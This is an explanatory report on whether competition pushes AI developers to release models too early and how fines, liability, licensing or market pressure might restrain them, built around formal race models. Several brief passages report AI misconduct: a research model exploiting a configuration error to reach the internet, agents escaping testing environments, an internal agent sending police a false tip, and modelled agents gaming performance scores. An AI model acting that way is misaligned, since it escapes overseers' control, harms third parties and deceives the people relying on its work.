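# Competitive pressure, rushed AI releases and the effect of penalties

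## What a rushed release is and what counts as a penalty

AI companies compete to bring new systems to market. The first to do so may gain customers, revenue and influence that slower rivals struggle to win back, while much of the harm from a badly tested system can fall on people who neither built nor bought it. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether this competition leads developers to release risky systems too early, and about whether fines, lawsuits and other penalties would make them wait.

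The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with contributions from over 100 experts, says that companies "may" face a trade-off between testing and speed. A developer that delays a release to do more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Many of the possible harms fall on third parties, and it remains unclear how far existing law would make developers pay for them. The report treats this as a market failure, meaning that the developer's own costs leave out part of the product's cost to society. It does not measure how often developers have given up testing for speed.

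### From training to public release

The systems in dispute are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write text and computer code and carry out long tasks on a computer. A developer first trains the model on a very large amount of data. This takes weeks or months and, according to Bengio and colleagues, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model for particular uses, alternating between further training and tests until the results meet its specifications. Finally, it combines the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, to make a working product.

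Companies usually deploy a model internally, to their own employees, before they release it to the public. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may keep a model internal for its whole lifetime. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on external release.

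A model can nevertheless put the public at risk before its release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives several reasons. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Employees could misuse the model in secret. The model itself could pursue unintended goals while acting with little supervision. Testing just before public release is too late to guard against these risks, so METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

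Events in 2026 support METR's claim. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of that kind. OpenAI cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported a second pause from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

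Both AI companies and outsiders test models for release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for instance, includes the company's own assessments of weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation risks as well as independent external tests. How much outsiders can find depends on their access and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum of 20 business days for outside evaluators, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found no frontier company that appeared to have given them longer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a different arrangement in which four outside organisations, including METR, examine the company's models and safeguards on site.

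Access then widens in steps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which records what AI companies disclose, found that seven developers describe their release stages. Google says it tests a model inside the company, then with trusted outside testers, then releases it to a small share of users, and may add countries and languages one at a time. The steps can be short. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to a very limited group of testers working on cybersecurity defence. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's general release 13 days later. Anthropic splits access by user as well as by date. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents one underlying model under two names: Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos,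 for which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research must apply.

A developer in a hurry can save time at any of these points. It can give staff a model before testing its capabilities, or give outside evaluators only the minimum period. It can bring those evaluators in too late for their findings to change the product. It can also shorten the trial with limited users, or fix only the faults that are quick to fix. But a company can also save time without reducing safety, because running two tests at once or hiring more testers produces the same evidence sooner. The number of days before a release is therefore a poor measure of whether it was rushed. The 13 days between Argon's two openings also leave out any testing Google did before the first.

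### Externality, first-mover advantage and business stealing

Two ice-cream vans driving to the same beach illustrate how a firm's interest in speed can differ from everyone else's. Suppose that at normal speed they arrive together and make $150 each. If one speeds, it arrives first and makes $240, while the other makes $70. The speeding van's extra $90 is the *first-mover advantage*. Only $10 of it is new money, from people who would otherwise have given up waiting. The slower van would have earned the other $80, so that part adds nothing to the vans' combined earnings. It is called *business stealing*, though the term implies no wrongdoing.

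Speeding also endangers people along the road. Suppose this danger costs them an average of $40 a trip, counting the many trips when nobody gets hurt. The driver pays none of that $40, which makes it an *externality*. The driver ends up $90 better off, but the two van drivers and the people along the road together end up $30 worse off.

The other driver now has a reason to speed too. If both speed, they arrive together again and make perhaps $155 each, but the road is twice as dangerous as with one speeding van. Neither can sensibly slow down alone, because the one who does will make only $70. This is a race in the economist's sense. It requires only a reward for arriving first and a danger that somebody else bears, so it can happen without malice or carelessness.

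AI has clear cases of the externality. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that lets people make sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts. It is much less clear how large the first-mover advantage in AI is, and how much of it is business stealing.

### When a release is rushed

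A release is rushed if more testing, or the safeguards that testing would have prompted, would have reduced the expected harm to others by more than the delay would have cost everyone. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. In symbols, let *H*(0) be the expected harm to others from releasing today, *H*(*t*) the expected harm after *t* more weeks of work, and *C*(*t*) the cost of waiting that long. The release is rushed if, for some delay *t*,

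*H*(0) − *H*(*t*) > *C*(*t*).

"Everyone" includes the users who have to wait, the people the system would have helped in the meantime, the developer, and the developer's rivals. Business stealing therefore cancels out of the sum, because a rival gains what the developer loses to it by waiting.

In a hypothetical case, four more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1%, which lowers expected harm by $20 million. The delay would cost users $8 million in benefits and the developer $50 million in profit, but $45 million of that profit would go to a rival. The net cost of waiting is therefore $13 million ($8 million plus $5 million), which is less than the $20 million reduction in expected harm, so a release today is rushed. But the developer itself would lose $50 million by waiting, so it might release today even if it had to pay for all the harm. This is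 one reason people disagree about how large a penalty needs to be.

Now suppose the same four weeks would cut the chance of the accident only from 2% to 1.8%. Waiting would save $4 million but still cost $13 million. The developer releases on the same day as before, and the release is fast but not rushed.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a possible real case. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics, safeguards send the query to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. To release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", the company set these safeguards so cautiously that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they came into play in less than 5% of sessions on average. One downside of the speed was therefore that users sometimes got the weaker model's answer to a harmless question. Whether the release met the standard depends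 on how well the safeguards caught dangerous requests, and a company's launch announcement is weak evidence of that.

In practice, nobody can measure *H* directly. Bengio and colleagues report that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the world, and that models have become better at telling a test from real use. Another month of poor tests may therefore add very little safety. But some releases are irreversible. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them for anyone to download, so finding a fault before release is worth more than it would be for a model that the developer can switch off.

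The standard also depends on what the developer knew, or could have found out, on the day of release. Later harm is an unreliable sign of rushing, because a carefully tested system may still cause an accident and a rushed one may by luck hurt nobody. The same comparison applies to the earlier decision to let employees use a model, since that can also put outsiders at risk.

### The kinds of penalty

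In this debate, a penalty is broadly any loss that a developer suffers because it released a risky system or broke a rule about doing so. For a decision made in advance, the relevant figure is the expected penalty, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that the developer will bear it. A $100 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of being enforced counts for about as much as a certain fine of $10 million. The main kinds of penalty have different triggers, though the details vary by country.

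| Penalty | What triggers it | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Breaking a rule, whether or not anyone got hurt | Money, paid to the state |
| Damages for negligence | Harm, with proof that the developer took less than reasonable care and so caused it | Compensation to the victim |
| Damages under strict liability | Harm that the product or activity caused, however careful the developer was | Compensation to the victim |
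| Punitive damages | Harm, together with conduct that a court finds malicious or reckless | A further sum on top of compensation |
| Surrender of profits | A gain made through a legal wrong | The gain, even if it exceeds the victim's loss |
| Court order | A breach of the law, or a serious threat of one | The freedom to carry on as before |
| Loss of permission to operate | Failure to meet a licence condition, or an official finding of danger | Sales, for as long as the ban lasts |
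| Criminal liability | An offence, usually one that requires intent or recklessness | Fines and, for individuals, possibly prison |
| Lost customers | Buyers learn of a fault and go elsewhere | Revenue |

A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a required test before anything has gone wrong, whereas damages are available only after someone has been harmed. What the victim must then prove depends on the liability rule. Suppose an ice-cream van hits a child who runs into the road, even though the driver was watching the road and keeping to the speed limit. The driver owes nothing under negligence but would owe compensation under strict liability. A negligence case against an AI developer depends on how good the testing was, and the company holds most of the records. Under strict liability the quality of the testing doesn't matter, but the victim must still show that the system caused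 the harm, which can also be hard. Bengio and colleagues note that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the builders of applications, the businesses that deploy them and the users.

Surrender of profits takes away what the wrongdoer gained. For the speeding van, that would be the $90 made by arriving early, whereas compensation would cover only the injuries.

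Court orders and lost permission take more time than money from a developer, and in a race the lost time may hurt more. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's AI agents had escaped from testing environments. EconoTimes reported that the state wants a court order requiring safeguards. A developer can also lose permission without being found at fault. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* described a request that OpenAI stagger a launch, with separate approval for each customer, about two weeks after a government directive took Anthropic's most capable models off the market. The worry in OpenAI's case was how such a model could be misused. The aim was to prevent harm, not to punish, but a company that expects such treatment has much the same reason to prepare its case for safety early as one that expects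 a penalty.

Losing customers is the one penalty that no official has to impose. But buyers mostly leave over faults that hurt them. They may never hear about harm to strangers, or may not mind it enough to switch.

### Five positions and the facts that divide them

Some writers hold that rivalry makes developers release too early, because each would lose out by waiting while the others release. Others hold that developers already hold back without being penalised, since a bad release can drive away customers and damage their reputation. Supporters of liability want developers to pay for the harm they risk, so that they consider the danger to other people when deciding whether to release. Supporters of licensing prefer to require permission before release, because they think a payment afterwards comes too late for the worst harms. Opponents of heavy penalties expect them to delay useful systems,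 encourage secrecy and favour the firms that can best afford lawyers. A person may hold several of these views at once, such as that rivalry is dangerous and that damages are the wrong remedy for it.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If customers switch freely to whichever model is best that month, a developer loses little by releasing late, and the argument that competition rushes releases is weaker. It is stronger if companies have dropped tests when a competitor was about to launch. The case for liability depends on how often victims could trace a harm to a developer, and on whether the developer could pay for a very large one. Licensing makes sense only if an examiner can recognise a dangerous model before its public release, and it is unclear whether current tests make that possible. The effect of heavy penalties depends on whether companies respond by testing more, being less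 open about what their tests find, or keeping their most capable models for internal use, where outsiders know least about the risks.

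## The case that rivalry makes developers release too early

A developer that waits alone may lose business without making the public any safer, because a rival can release a system that is just as dangerous. Economists and AI researchers have used mathematical models of this argument to work out how far rivalry would push developers under stated assumptions. Most of these models describe a race to build a very powerful AI, where both the prize and the danger are larger than in an ordinary product launch.

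### A race in which safety costs speed

Later work often starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first, so any increase in safety slows a team by an equal amount. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

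If the AI is safe, the winning team gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose at first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams then face the same choice and settle on the same *s*, which gives each a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous. That matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Cutting safety pays as long as

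*se*/*µ* > 1/*n*.

The teams stop cutting at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, they never start.

If two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 were both perfectly safe, either could cut its safety by 0.01 and gain 0.010 from a better chance of winning, while losing only 0.005 from the added risk of disaster. Both therefore cut, and they keep cutting at *s* = 0.8, where the gain is 0.008 and still exceeds the loss. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed perfectly safe, so cutting safety has only halved its expected payoff. A team without rivals would have chosen total safety, because speed in this model is useful only for beating another team.

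Knowing their own or each other's capability makes the teams less careful. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its safety to *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it loses, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile until the leader cuts its own safety to Δ/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.2 has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

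With *µ* = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster throughout the table, and more teams increase it in every column. But more teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. At *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and only 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams cut safety under those conditions, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

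The finding about information is less secure than the others. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states competing over a dangerous military technology, found that revealing rivals' capabilities reduces risk when states discover they are far apart, because they then compete less, but increases it when they are close. Openness between AI developers could have the same effects.

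### Racing towards an expected loss

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team's payoff can fall below zero, so entering the race is never a mistake. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for worse outcomes. In its model, firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm splits its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When more firms divide the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

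The model also has a critical number of firms, below which AGI is worth having for the firm that achieves it. When there are more firms than this, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an announcement by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

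A made-up case shows how this can be rational. Two firms could build AGI. Building it first without a catastrophe would be worth $100 billion to a firm's owners, and the loser would get nothing. Whoever built it, there would be a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which each firm's owners would count as a $500 billion loss. If both firms race, each can expect to gain $40 billion (half of 80% of $100 billion) and lose $100 billion, a net loss of $60 billion. A firm that drops out while its rival continues still expects to lose the $100 billion and gains nothing, so it stays in, although both would be better off if neither raced.

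The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether or not the firm races, so it cancels out and does not affect the firm's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same cancellation to explain why competitors might deploy a technology early even though its expected value is negative.

The example also has a second stable outcome, in which both firms stop. If the rival had reliably given up, racing alone would be worth minus $20 billion, so the remaining firm would stop too. This fits a finding from the full model, reported by the Harris School of Public Policy, that competitors slow down when one firm credibly promises caution. The second outcome also gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the need to keep up. An executive who calls for regulation while spending billions on development may therefore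 be sincere about both.

Limits on computing power don't always reduce the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but increases the danger only when there are more firms than the critical number. Below that number, extra resources reduce the danger because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

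Rivalry could hurry developers through business stealing and through an externality, the harm that each one's haste does to the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two. The distinction matters for penalties because making a developer pay for harm may not reduce the reward for business stealing.

The model covers three AI companies from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Safety researchers learn at a steady rate, so slower AI progress gives them more time before the most dangerous systems arrive. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and a year's lead multiplies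 a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

A company that arrives a month sooner gains 0.25%, because it doesn't have to wait as long for its money, and another 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. Against this total of 2.75% it sets the extra danger to its own business. But one company's haste adds only a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up together. A company will therefore accept another month of delay only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period.)

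Under a rule that set the same pace for everyone, the three companies would arrive together and each would keep a one-in-three chance of the prize. Speed would no longer win business from anyone, and they would accept another month for a reduction of just 0.25%. In general, the reduction that a racing company demands is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, ordinary impatience contributes 0.25 percentage points, the harm to the other companies 0.5, and the contest for the prize 7.5.

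Gan then removes each force in turn. The 37-month figure in the second row comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The "common rule" in the last row maximises the companies' joint value, which excludes value to customers and the general public.

| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
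| They race for the prize, but each counts in full the danger its research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize, but each still ignores the harm to the others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, that step accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If Gan removes it second, after the companies have begun to count all the danger they add, it accounts for only 39%. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because ignoring danger multiplies the effect of the contest. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger reacts three times as strongly to any reward for speed as one that counts all of it.

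These percentages depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them a scenario, not an estimate. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result, without using data on customers or profits. The contest's large role therefore follows partly from this choice. If the contest were half as strong, the period would last about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

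The result depends just as much on the assumed danger. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first, 20% if removed second and 44% on average. If the chance were below about 12%, impatience and neglect of the harm to others would be enough to push companies past the assumed pace, even without the contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, but argues that the danger of an all-out race should be higher than such general estimates. The model is good evidence that a contest can greatly magnify a small neglect of other people's risk, but weak evidence of how much it does so in the AI industry.

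The common rule is also extreme, since it would nearly halt capability research. A milder rule that delayed arrival by no more than a year would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. Any such rule would also have to deal with foreign competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that countries may be reluctant to slow their own developers if they believe others are not doing the same.

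### Restraint by one company and audits of all

In Gan's model, voluntary restraint by a single company reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that rivals respond to restraint, but in Gan's model they respond only in part.

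Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In the model, the companies race as fast as before because each still gains as much from arriving early.

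Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. If each company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The companies would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. That would leave nothing for customers, which is possible only because the companies in Gan's model earn nothing from customers along the way. Real companies need the revenue and would probably speed up less. Even so, a company that has passed its audit may feel able to release sooner.

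### Whether rivals could agree to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with remarks two chief executives made at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

In the model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. Each firm compares the chance of disaster with how fast its profit would grow if it kept going while its rival stood still. If profit would grow by 5% and the chance of disaster over the same time is 3%, the firm carries on. If the chance of disaster is 6%, it prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too. When each firm can see at once what the other does, the race never goes beyond the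 point where both prefer to stop. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop as well. Competition carries the technology further than a single firm would take it, but it doesn't make disaster certain.

Slow detection can change this, because a firm that stops loses ground, and the danger continues, until its rival notices. If the delay is too long, racing forever can become self-enforcing, although the firms might also settle on stopping. The delay may have to be very long. In the paper's numerical example, disaster would occur after one unit of time on average if neither firm stopped, but two firms that trusted each other to be rational would race forever only if news of a stop took more than 15 units to arrive.

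Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm's rival might be a type that never stops. A rival that thought the danger negligible would behave this way. If each firm considers this likely enough, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. With moderate trust, the firms may stop together or race forever. Faster monitoring can then make things worse, because each firm risks less by continuing until it sees the other stop. A race may therefore continue even though both firms would prefer to end it and each could verify that the other had stopped.

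The model assumes that a firm can't start again once it has stopped, but OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were both temporary. When firms can resume, threats to do so may prolong a race. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same threats can support an earlier stop, since a firm that races while its rival has stopped can expect the rival to start again.

### What the argument assumes

In all these models, a firm gets a reward for finishing ahead of the others. Without that reward, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no reason to cut safety. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study what happens when the reward shrinks because every team has promised to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose two teams know each other's capability and would find losing as bad as a disaster. If they pledge half of the prize to causes whose success they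 value 60% as much as their own, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 49% by the paper's formulas. The pledge lowers the risk because the loser still gets some of what it cares about, so a team gains less by overtaking its rival.

Sharing discoveries could have a similar effect. If the companies in Gan's model published every advance in capability immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The prize in an ordinary product launch may also be much smaller than in these models where customers can switch freely, unless an early lead brings a lasting advantage, such as data, long contracts or a faster start on the next model.

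The argument also requires that safety take time the developer could have used to get ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions set a team back least when *µ* is high, since skill then matters far more than skipping precautions. At full enmity, two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, choose total safety once *µ* reaches 2, but run a 90% chance of disaster at *µ* = 0.2. A developer that can test while it finishes the rest of its product is closer to the high-*µ* case, while one that must hold back a finished model for a month is closer to the low-*µ* case.

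The argument holds only if delay improves safety as well as putting the developer at a disadvantage. If Gan's safety researchers learned nothing from extra time, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a rule common to all developers would not delay releases. This objection is serious where existing tests are poor, but it doesn't apply when a developer skips a test already known to find dangerous faults.

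Greater danger can shorten or prolong the race, depending on whether stopping removes the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher chance of disaster makes firms stop sooner. Similarly, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later model by the same two economists, racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, and slowing down is the only one when risk is high. But Fudenberg and Koh also consider danger that persists after development stops. In that case, firms already facing a high risk have less future profit to protect, so a uniformly higher risk can prolong the race.

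Finally, in all of these models, the firm that causes a disaster suffers from it. As Bova and colleagues note, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts all the firms equally. Many harms from AI, such as sexual images made without consent, may not hurt the developer at all. If all the harm in Armstrong and colleagues' race fell on outsiders, the winner would receive its full payoff whether or not its AI was safe, and no firm would have a selfish reason to take precautions that slowed it down. But a developer with no rivals would also neglect such harm if preventing it took any money or effort. Rivalry can make that neglect worse, but reducing the number of competitors would not end it.

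## The case that developers hold back without being penalised

Some economists and AI executives argue that developers have reasons of their own to hold back, even if no court or regulator makes them. A catastrophe could destroy the company that caused it, and a lesser failure could still drive away customers and staff. The race models already include the risk of catastrophe, and their firms race even though a disaster would wipe out every firm's payoff. But in several of those models, each firm chooses its speed only once. A firm that can watch its rival and change speed could instead slow down for as long as the rival does too.

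### When fear of disaster stops a race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the later of Fudenberg and Koh's two models, two firms choose how fast to develop a technology and can change speed at any moment. Speed 0 is a pause and speed 1 is the maximum. Safety research advances on its own at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the level safety research has reached. Once the more capable firm passes that level, a disaster could happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

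Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. At full speed these rates are *α* and *β*, with *α* larger than *β*, so when both firms race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*.

The model compares two plans of action, called profiles. In the *racing profile*, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the *pacing profile*, firms that are tied race only until they reach the safety level, then advance along it together at speed *g*. If they have overshot it moderately, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader picks the best moment, if there is one, to stop and wait for it.

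A made-up example shows when each plan is stable, meaning that neither firm could gain by departing from it alone. Suppose that racing raises a firm's profit by 10% a year, that a racing rival lowers it by 4%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 6% a year if both firms race and by 3% if both pace. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same however far the leader is past the safety level. If that risk is below 3% a year, the firms gain more from the extra growth than they lose from the danger, so they race. In general, this lower limit is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

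When the risk is above 3% a year, both firms would rather pace together, but each still has to consider what the other will do. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, has just reached the safety level, and knows that its rival will never slow down. Slowing to the safe speed would avoid the danger until the rival catches up, but the firm would give up half of its 10% growth, and the rival's progress would hurt it as much as before. Slowing is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5% a year, or (1 − *g*)*α* in general.

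| Yearly risk of disaster past the safety level | Is racing stable? | Is pacing stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Yes | No |
| 3% to 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | No | Yes |

(Where the risk grows with distance, the model uses an *effective hazard*, the constant risk that would make racing from the safety level worth the same.)

In the middle band, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader that waits for a rival that never slows down ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The same wait is worthwhile if the rival would slow down after catching up.

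Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed in the example above, the limits would fall to 1.5% and 2.5%, and a 4% risk would rule out racing. But if safety is already far behind, the leader loses too much growth by waiting for it, and races forever even under the pacing profile.

The firms in this model care only about profit. With a 2% yearly risk of disaster, they would knowingly race despite an 18% chance of disaster over ten years, however many other people it would hurt. As in the earlier race models, they have no reason to prevent an accident that injures the public but leaves both companies in business.

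### Secret progress

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. In a further version of the model, a new capability becomes visible and starts to earn money only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm could pretend to hold back, race in secret during the lag, and have a lasting lead by the time its rival responded.

In the middle band, firms therefore pace only if the lag is short enough. With a 4% yearly risk and an 8% discount rate, the paper's formulas put the longest tolerable lag at about 13 years in the example above. That figure depends on slow growth. If profits, discounting and risk all moved ten times as fast, the limit would be about 15 months, or under seven months if the yearly risk were 35% instead of 40%. Above the band, firms pace however long the lag is.

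*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators working inside a company, such as METR's, could shorten the lag by revealing progress before deployment. The case for such evaluators may be stronger than the model implies, because in the model hidden systems are harmless until release, but METR has argued that a developer's internal use of an AI system can already endanger the public.

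### Customers, investors and staff

Smaller losses might also restrain a developer. A company that buys an AI agent to write software wants software that works, so it has reason to avoid an agent that only appears to do the job. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models how far such commercial pressure can go. Firms in the model give computing power to AI agents that value both the firm's profit and a score of their own, which they might earn by passing a performance test without doing the work. When the agents divert more computing power to the score, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Lower wages make useful work more profitable at the margin, so the agents have more reason to return to it.

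Diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy. This weakens the discipline, because the loss would reduce profits without affecting the agents' scores. Each investor in AI treats that chance as fixed, although investors together increase it, so they may install too much AI. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers and found little diversion "for now", but these estimates are weak evidence because they come from the systems being assessed. The more useful finding is that markets are much better at punishing a firm for failures that lose it business than for danger that all firms share.

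The behaviour of customers and investors in 2026 gives the argument little support. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reported that Meta's AI assistant, Muse, rose to the top of Apple's App Store in September and that Wall Street had become optimistic about its revenue. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, openly rejects a coordinated slowdown. Muse's success suggests that buyers don't avoid a company for refusing to slow down. It doesn't show that they want dangerous products, because Muse may be as safe as its competitors.

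Pressure from shareholders may even make developers more cautious. OpenAI put off selling shares to the public in 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better in private ownership.

Companies fear for their reputations. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had begun planning for the public and political backlash after a major AI incident. Such planning shows that they expect an incident to hurt their companies, but a company can prepare for a backlash without making the incident less likely. An incident also damages a company's reputation only if people find out about it. Kahn describes how one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in US visa applications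 and sent police a false tip about a murder. The authorities heard about it only months later, apparently because Anthropic had only just found the incidents in its records.

The evidence is better for staff, whom AI companies compete to hire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company set out to make safety something developers compete on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few had done so, the other companies nearly always became much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

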